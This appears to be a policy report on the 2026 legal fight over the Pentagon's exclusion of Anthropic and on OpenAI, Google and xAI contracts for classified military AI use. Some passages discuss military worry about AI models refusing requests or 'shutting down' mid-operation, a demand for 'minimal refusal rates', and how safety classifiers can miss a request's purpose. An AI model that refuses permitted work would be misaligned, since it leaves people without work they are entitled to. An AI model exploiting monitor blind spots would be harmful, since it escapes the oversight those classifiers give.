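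The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before acting.

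She doubted that officials believed their own warnings for two reasons. Michael sent his "very close" email the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and the government was interested in Mythos, a new Anthropic model, which would be strange if officials suspected the company of planning sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

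The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors and did not defend it. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it did not win any right to keep its contract or its limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor and could lawfully end its dealings with Anthropic, as long as it did not also punish the company for its speech.

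### The D.C. Circuit ruling of 25 September

Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law behind section 4713 lets an excluded company petition that court without first going to a lower one.

On 8 April, the three-judge panel there unanimously refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The panel compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, while Karen LeCraft Henderson criticized his decision, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical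 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon then reconsidered the designation and confirmed it in June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

The judges split the same way in the D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion upholding the designation, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution. It reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, and that the Pentagon had enough grounds to think keeping Claude in its systems endangered national security. It also rejected the retaliation claim.

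Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage that best explains the result, in which Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

A model trained to be cautious might refuse a request at a critical moment, even if nobody at Anthropic has touched it since the Pentagon installed it. Although the government conceded in California that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, Katsas's concern therefore still applies. A commander could reasonably share this concern, and it is a better argument than the one about hidden back doors.

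It fits the dispute over the clause less well. The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, and no switch or filter enforced them. They could not have made Claude shut down, and Claude would have refused the same requests without them. The Pentagon could look for troublesome refusals when it tests each model before approval. But those tests can't cover every wartime situation, and judges are poorly placed to say how much remaining risk a defence secretary should accept.

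The wording of Section 4713 was also more favourable to the government. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, which is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent. In its brief, Anthropic argued that Congress had still meant "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors". It also argued that Hegseth had ignored the procedure the law required, did not qualify for its emergency exception and had failed to consider narrower measures.

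Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to other threats. Anthropic had also cited dictionary definitions of "malice", "manipulation" and "sabotage". The more serious part of the criticism is about Congress's purpose, because if "manipulate" includes insisting on contract terms, Congress gave the Pentagon power over ordinary business disputes, apparently without discussing it.

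Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic *did* meet the definition, but that must be a slip for "did not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority. On that reading, if a refusal to change contract terms is not the kind of risk the law covers, Hegseth could not use the law, however sincere his worries. Judges would then not need to ask how far to defer to him about risk. Henderson had joined the April order refusing to suspend the designation, so she was not simply more willing than the others to interfere with the Pentagon in wartime.

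### How both rulings can stand

The courts were reviewing different government actions under different laws. This is where each of them stood at the start of December 2026:

| Government action | Legal basis | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Presidential order | California court blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | California court struck it down |
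| Designation under section 3252 | 2010 law on national security systems | California court struck it down |
| Designation under section 4713 | 2018 law on federal supply chains | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but not in work for their other customers. Civilian agencies can buy Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the surviving restrictions similarly.

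The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. One explanation is that the D.C. Circuit reviewed only one designation with a narrower effect, whereas Lin judged the measures together, including a boycott that reached far beyond military work and had no basis in law. Such excess is good evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. But the same officials made both designations in the same week, during the same dispute, so scope probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two courts also deferred to the Pentagon to very different degrees.

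Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and only the Supreme Court could issue a ruling that binds both courts.

### What a supplier risks by refusing

No supplier can use either ruling to make the Pentagon accept a limit. Anthropic itself told the D.C. Circuit that the department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. A company that is prepared to lose the Pentagon as a customer can therefore refuse to widen the permitted uses of its model, but it can't stop the military from getting the same use from a competitor. The Pentagon was already turning to Anthropic's rivals.

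Under Lin's reasoning, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms and publicly explains why risks losing only the Pentagon's business, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning means it may also lose the business of every contractor that would have used its product in Pentagon work.

That second cost can be large. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic made this estimate while seeking an injunction, and included measures that Lin later blocked. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

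Out of caution, contractors may avoid Anthropic more than the law requires, and so partly carry out Hegseth's unlawful boycott without being ordered to. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude for both civilian and military customers would have to keep the two uses separate and be able to prove it, and may find it cheaper to drop Claude.

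The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained that the appeals ruling widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). It is hard to tell how much wider that range now is. The majority was considering a model the military already depended on, so a company that states its limits before the Pentagon installs its product may be at less risk than one that defends them afterwards. If so, suppliers are safer insisting on limits at the start of a relationship, when they know least about how the military will use their products.

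### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case *en banc*, before all its active judges instead of a panel of three. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

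In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government has apparently not appealed her August decision, and neither side has announced a settlement. In mid-November, the request for a rehearing was still pending and the section 4713 designation was in force.

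## OpenAI, Google and xAI move onto classified networks

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". xAI had reportedly made a similar deal a few days earlier, and Google followed in April. All three accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, though OpenAI and Google attached some limits to it.

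The clause had mattered much less while these companies worked on unclassified systems. In mid-February, the Pentagon was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An official conceded that their makers were "just behind" Anthropic in specialised government applications. A source told Axios that people on unclassified networks would use the models to make PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons. The military plans operations on classified networks, and executives at OpenAI and Google privately shared some of Anthropic's concerns about how it might use their models there.

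### OpenAI's red lines and the contract behind them

The next day, OpenAI published its own account of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out three red lines. They rule out mass surveillance within the United States, letting a model direct autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions, such as scoring citizens in a "social credit" system. Anthropic had insisted on limits only for surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

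It also published extracts from the contract, and their wording is narrower than the red lines.

| Red line | Contract wording of 27 February | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct" them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Cases in which no rule requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | The system may not take over decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Important decisions that no rule reserves for a human |
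| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with the Fourth Amendment and other listed laws | Monitoring under some constraint, and data the law may not treat as private, such as records bought from brokers |

The gap is widest for weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than human control. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, OpenAI's clause doesn't prohibit the Pentagon from letting the model direct it. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems, but the directive already required that.

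OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The new language prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The amendment dropped the word "mass", so it appears to protect individual Americans as well as the whole population. But it covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst used the model to search a foreign suspect's messages and the model summarised an American's replies, the Pentagon could argue that the search was allowed because nobody set out to monitor the American. Warren later asked Hegseth whether the contracts permitted "incidental" surveillance of this kind.

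### Do limits tied to existing law add anything?

If a contract allows every lawful use, a ban on unlawful uses seems to add no further restriction. The Intercept concluded that OpenAI's deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal". Warren thought any such standard "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language for the Pentagon to demand.

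One of OpenAI's three answers is that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. This adds to the protection the law gives, because OpenAI would not have to wait for a prosecutor or a court to act on a violation. But it would first have to find out about the violation, and then confront a customer that had just tried to cut a rival off from every military contractor.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not widen its permitted uses by relaxing them. That would address the most worrying feature of an "all lawful uses" clause, that permissions can grow without the supplier's agreement. The published extracts only partly support the claim. They give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but only in the sentence about testing. They list the surveillance laws by their ordinary titles,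 alongside "applicable DoD directives", without specifying the versions in force in February 2026. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that "applicable" means applicable at the time of use. A part of the contract that OpenAI did not quote may settle the point.

OpenAI's last answer is that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes this explicit. Agreeing on that interpretation helps, because government lawyers will find it harder to change their minds later. But it would not have satisfied Amodei, who worried about surveillance assembled from steps that are each legal. The March amendment comes closer to addressing his concern. Buying location records may be lawful, but the Pentagon has now agreed not to use them with OpenAI's models to track Americans deliberately. This is the clearest case in which the contract forbids something the law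 might allow, although the amendment begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", a phrase whose effect the two sides could dispute.

The surveillance limit therefore adds something to the clause and the weapons limit adds very little.

The surveillance terms also make the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic harder to understand. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that the Pentagon had not explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). If the Pentagon had no plans for such surveillance, as it told OpenAI, accepting Anthropic's ban would have restricted it as little as accepting OpenAI's. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it had not offered Anthropic.

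### OpenAI's technical safeguards

For weapons, OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as drones, and would keep full control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that flag or block prohibited requests). OpenAI staff with security clearances would help the government use the system, and its safety researchers would stay involved. The company said these measures would let it "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines.

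Anthropic had none of this control over Claude Gov on classified networks. OpenAI said that other companies had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes Anthropic's approach. Anthropic's prohibitions were unconditional, but it could not enforce them, whereas OpenAI said it could enforce its own more qualified prohibitions.

OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would be impossible under the contract because such weapons need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. A cloud model could also help choose targets hours before a launch, and none of OpenAI's red lines forbids that if a human makes the decision.

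Classifiers have a different weakness, because they analyze only the request, not the purpose behind it. A request to map the movements of 500 phones looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign militants or American protesters. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to tell the difference, but only if the military lets them see enough of the operation.

### What the released contract documents add

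The documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit include a contract amendment dated 27 February. Under the amendment, OpenAI would embed engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers could go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and the headquarters for a particular theatre of war.

OpenAI had already disclosed that its engineers would work with the government, but it had presented them as a safeguard. They might well be one, since engineers who sit with the users have a good chance of noticing misuse, but they are also there to make the product useful to those users. OpenAI's employees may now work in the headquarters that plan and direct military operations, although the documents don't show whether any have been sent there. Critics care most about closeness to the use of force, and by that measure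 the change is considerable for a company that had described its 2025 contract as a way to improve administration.

The fully redacted "System Oversight" section is part of this amendment. It may set out the powers OpenAI described in public, or weaker ones. The documents released for xAI and Google contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. The section's absence is therefore weak evidence that they have less oversight. Altman called OpenAI's deal "definitely rushed".

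### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Another released document led to a dispute over what OpenAI had promised. A version of the contract numbered P00003 called for the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003.

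The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would supply the correct one, but gave no date.

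OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, promised The Intercept a full explanation of the mix-up and then stopped replying.

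OpenAI's version is plausible. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and the paper signed in February could refer to a later text with the same number. But the lawyer's first answer and the missing draft marking make it less likely, and "active" would be a careful choice of word if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase. The corrected contract would probably settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced it when The Intercept published its story in September. The 27 February version has a section with the same Mission Models heading, but the government redacted its text.

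Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards", but it could mean something milder. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, so any military customer will want fewer refusals. A supplier can also train a model to refuse less and still block some requests with a separate classifier. The draft did not say which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, so it does not give enough information to judge the request.

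Khlaaf also objected to private companies setting guardrails for war at all, because she thinks this is the state's responsibility. The Pentagon had made much the same argument to Anthropic, although it was complaining about too many restrictions and Khlaaf about too few.

### xAI's and Google's terms

Much less is known about xAI's agreement. Warren's letter cites an Axios report from 23 February, four days before OpenAI's deal, that xAI and the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had accepted terms similar to the "any lawful purpose" language in Google's deal. The contract may include limits, but none are publicly known. xAI also mentioned no restrictions when it entered the government market in 2025.

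Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The full terms are classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes, so the public knows about the deal mainly from reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that one sentence of the agreement limits two uses of the system: autonomous weapons, with the choice of targets counted among them, and mass surveillance at home. Under that sentence, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for either unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. The oversight condition also weakens the limit considerably, since the Pentagon can let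 Gemini select targets if it considers the human oversight appropriate. One could even read the sentence as allowing mass surveillance under proper supervision.

The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google's contract is the more permissive of the two, and on these terms it is. One advantage of Google's wording is that it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published extracts do not.

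Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal, writing that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The reported wording supports his criticism. Google seems to have wanted tighter limits. During the negotiations, Erin Woo reported in The Information that the company had proposed extra language to restrict how the Pentagon could use its AI. It is unclear whether the sentence about surveillance and weapons is what Google asked for or what was left after bargaining.

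### Google's staff protest again

Some Google employees had tried to prevent this outcome. More than 875 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Malwarebytes (2026). They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. They thought this strategy would work only if nobody knew the others' positions.

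By the end of April, both employers had accepted the clause. Google faced another staff backlash. Management had backed down over Project Maven in 2018, but this time it did not, and told employees in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

Fortune points to a difference between the two disputes that helps explain this. Google can now say that its competitors have accepted similar terms and that refusing could carry serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's experience made the argument about risk much more credible. The staff who signed the open letter understood the problem correctly, but knowing where their colleagues stood was not enough. They needed executives at several companies to refuse together, but OpenAI signed its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

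OpenAI said it signed because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and had told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government made the designation anyway. By signing, OpenAI gave the Pentagon an alternative supplier when Anthropic's refusal would have hurt the Pentagon most.

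### Seven companies or eight?

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Some reports count seven companies and others eight because the Pentagon expanded the list that day. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the morning announcement named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Oracle (2026) issued its own press release the same day. The Department of War's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight.

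OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) develop frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud computing, and NVIDIA makes AI chips. Reflection is a startup backed by NVIDIA, and Warren noted in July that it had not yet released a model to the public. Emil Michael said the Pentagon had deliberately included open-source developers as well as the owners of closed models.

The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems, and permit "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not publish prices or starting dates. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The announcement is good evidence of what the Pentagon meant to permit, but it doesn't show that any of the eight companies had a new model running on a classified network that day.

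Michael said he signed so many companies because it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He had just seen what could happen when a sole supplier disagreed with the Pentagon. Having several suppliers protects the military if one falls behind technically, but it weakens the bargaining position of any company that wants to insist on a limit. Warren cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

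Her letter of 6 July asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements within two weeks. She also wanted to know:

- whether the terms were the same for every company, and whether OpenAI's had changed since February;
- whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets, with which tools, and how it checked their accuracy;
- whether it used AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data it had bought;
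- whether it planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons;
- how it tested competing models before choosing one for a task.

The question about the directive matters especially for OpenAI's contract, because a looser directive would show whether the company's limits are fixed as they stood in February. Documents from The Intercept's lawsuit later met a small part of the request for contract texts, and only for OpenAI.

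### GenAI.mil

Many more people use the companies' models on unclassified systems. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini, to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. By 1 May, 1.3 million of them had used it, writing "tens of millions of prompts" and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI agents.

A total of anywhere from 20 million to 99 million prompts over five months is only about 15 to 75 per user, or at most three or four a week. Warren complained that the Pentagon offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. That was a fair criticism, because a count of prompts doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

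OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, the same day as Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before ChatGPT's release. Vincent reported that both tools had approval for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the Pentagon intended ChatGPT Mil, its version of the chatbot, for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as travel forms. This is close to the administrative work OpenAI described when it won its first Pentagon contract in 2025, so that purpose continued alongside the company's work on classified networks.

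Officials have mixed opinions of the portal. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes one who refuses to look at a team member's work unless it has been through an AI model at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. That official complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. The Pentagon had counted hundreds of thousands of agents by May, so access to these features may vary between offices, or the official may have meant more capable agents than those the Pentagon counted.

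### Replacing Claude

The military also had to remove Claude from the classified systems that depended on it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was "simple". Rebuilding everything around the model was slow. Staff may have written instructions to suit the way one model responds, and software built to read answers in a certain format can fail when a new model words them differently.

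Some units moved away from Claude early. Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith said on 20 March that the Marines would not use it in the Maven Smart System, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Operations already under way were harder to change. That same week, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

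On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven Smart System and Palantir's other work had switched "months ago", and he expected to finish by the end of the month. The migration had slightly overrun the Pentagon's 180-day deadline, which was set in March and expired on 1 September, though the California court had blocked parts of the ban in the meantime. It is unclear whether Michael's figure included the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon and was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

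Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than both. He had led the fight with Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge, and he gave no test results. But his remarks do confirm that OpenAI's and xAI's models were by then in use inside the military's main targeting software. OpenAI still banned military use at the start of 2024, and its model now had the role in Maven that Claude had during the Iran campaign. What Maven's users do with it is not public.

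In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and cited reports from March that it was struggling to remove the model from critical systems. Michael's September figure and the October statement by Palantir's technology chief that Claude had "already been replaced" are more recent than those reports, although both men had an interest in saying so. By December 2026, the military had probably moved all or nearly all of its classified work to other models.

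Toh and Mullins's broader argument about dependence is stronger. The Pentagon mostly rents its AI, and Palantir owns the Maven Smart System even though taxpayers funded its development. Replacing Anthropic with several competitors made the military less dependent on one company's model, but the military still relies on private firms for the models and on Palantir for the software that connects them to its data. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee the most important parts of its AI, starting with the data systems, and to accept higher costs at first.

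It has also become harder to find out who is in charge of these systems. In the autumn, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found in late November that the office's website named only its two most senior officials. An anonymous source said that the Army colonel appointed in August to run the Maven programme no longer held the job, and the Pentagon would not confirm who did.

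## First purposes and later uses compared

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted similar Pentagon terms in 2026 but started from very different positions. The table compares each company's first stated purpose with the terms in force by late 2026 and the reported use closest to an attack. Google's row starts with the list of acceptable military work that the company published in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven.

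| Company | First stated purpose | Forbidden at the time | Permitted by late 2026 | Documented use closest to force | Who started each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024: cybersecurity, preventing suicide among veterans | Weapons, harming people, destroying property, surveillance of communications | All lawful purposes on classified networks, with qualified limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | ChatGPT in the Maven Smart System, tasks unknown | OpenAI dropped its ban; the Pentagon demanded the "all lawful uses" clause |
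| Anthropic | June 2024: analysis of foreign intelligence | Weapons, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, disinformation, censorship | Nothing at the Pentagon, which excludes Claude; in January 2026, most uses except autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were open or negotiable | "Target identification" in Iran, according to press reports | Anthropic wrote the exceptions; the Pentagon demanded the clause and Anthropic refused |
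| Google | June 2018: cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, search and rescue | Weapons, surveillance that violates international norms | Any lawful government purpose on classified networks, with weak limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Gemini on the GenAI.mil portal; no operation reported | Google dropped its pledge; the Pentagon demanded the clause |
| Meta | November 2024: aircraft maintenance, coding, planning operations | Military use by anyone outside the US exception | Military use by approved users in ten countries, NATO and EU institutions; any use of the newer Muse Glimmer model | Defense Llama in combatant commands; no operation reported | Meta granted the exception; contractors adapted the model |
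| xAI | July 2025: public services, science, health care, national security | Nothing announced | All lawful uses on classified networks, with no publicly known limits | Grok in the Maven Smart System, tasks unknown | xAI sought the work; the Pentagon set the clause |

The evidence about use is uneven across the companies. For OpenAI and xAI, it rests on remarks by the Pentagon's Emil Michael, whom Vincent quoted comparing their models' performance in Maven. For Anthropic, it comes mostly from unnamed sources.

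### How long each step took

OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril just under 11 months after dropping its ban on military use. It won its Pentagon contract six months later and agreed to classified use eight months after that. The classified-use agreement came a little over 25 months after OpenAI dropped the ban.

The companies widened their military work at different speeds. Anthropic announced its arrangement with Palantir four months after publishing its exceptions for intelligence analysis. The raid on Caracas, in which the military reportedly used Claude, came 18 months after those exceptions. Google kept its pledge on weapons for six years and eight months. After dropping it, Google won a Pentagon contract within about five months and agreed to classified use within 15 months. xAI went from its first contract to a reported deal on classified use in seven months. Scale AI already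 had Meta's Llama on classified networks when Meta announced its exception.

The time taken to reach a classified agreement fell from 25 months for OpenAI to 15 for Google and seven for xAI. All three companies made their deals within nine weeks of one another, between late February and late April 2026, when the Pentagon urgently needed alternatives to Claude. xAI's interval is short mainly because it started late, so the shorter intervals are weak evidence of growing eagerness.

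The earlier policy changes also came close together. Four competitors, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, loosened their rules on military use in little more than a year, and a good explanation has to account for that timing. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), a review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, says that all four opposed military uses at the start of 2024 and had changed course within a year. This slightly overstates the pattern, since Google took 13 months and Anthropic never had a general ban.

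### Scores on the four measures

The scores below are rough judgements of how far each company's position had moved by late 2026 from what it said at the start. A score of 0 means no clear change, 1 means some and 2 means a lot. The last column counts only documented use.

| Company | Tasks allowed | Customers | Network | Closeness to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
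| Anthropic, before its exclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's military work has moved furthest from its first purpose. It began with a research agency's contest to fix software bugs, and OpenAI's models are now on a portal for three million people and in the military's main targeting software. The uses Google permits have widened about as much, but the known uses of Gemini are office work, which is further from an attack than analysing drone footage, as Google did for Project Maven.

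Anthropic loosened its terms less than OpenAI or Google did, yet the reported uses of Claude are the most closely tied to killing. This is probably because Claude was the language model in Maven when the United States went to war with Iran. If Maven had used another company's model, reporters would presumably have written the same things about that model.

A low score can mean that a company's first offer was already broad, so it is not a sign of restraint. xAI offered so much on its first day that it had little left to add, and Meta's first list of uses already included planning operations. Meta's score for closeness to force could rise if soldiers use Anduril's headset in combat, since Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* reported that the device would rely on Llama.

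### Who did the widening

Until early 2025, the companies mostly rewrote their own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened a policy without any publicly known government demand. OpenAI quietly removed its prohibition in 2024, Google dropped its pledge in 2025, and Meta openly announced an exception to a ban that it kept. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models behave in simulated military crises, incorrectly states that OpenAI, Google and Meta all "quietly removed" their prohibitions in 2024.

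AI companies relaxed their rules on military use as part of a wider loosening of their ethical guidelines. Quartz cites the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, which had documented about 30 significant changes to such guidelines since 2023. The count covers many kinds of commitments, so it is weak evidence about military work alone.

Since autumn 2025, the Pentagon has pushed for most of the changes by demanding broader terms. OpenAI faced the "all lawful uses" clause in early February 2026, before the classified deal, when it agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Semafor reported that the company had spent months considering whether employees would accept this. Axios reported that by mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had also lifted their usual safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

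Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that each purchasing route divides rights and leverage differently between the government and the supplier. Most commonly, the government buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. A supplier should find it easier to keep its usual usage policy under that route than in a prototype agreement, where the two sides negotiate the terms from scratch.

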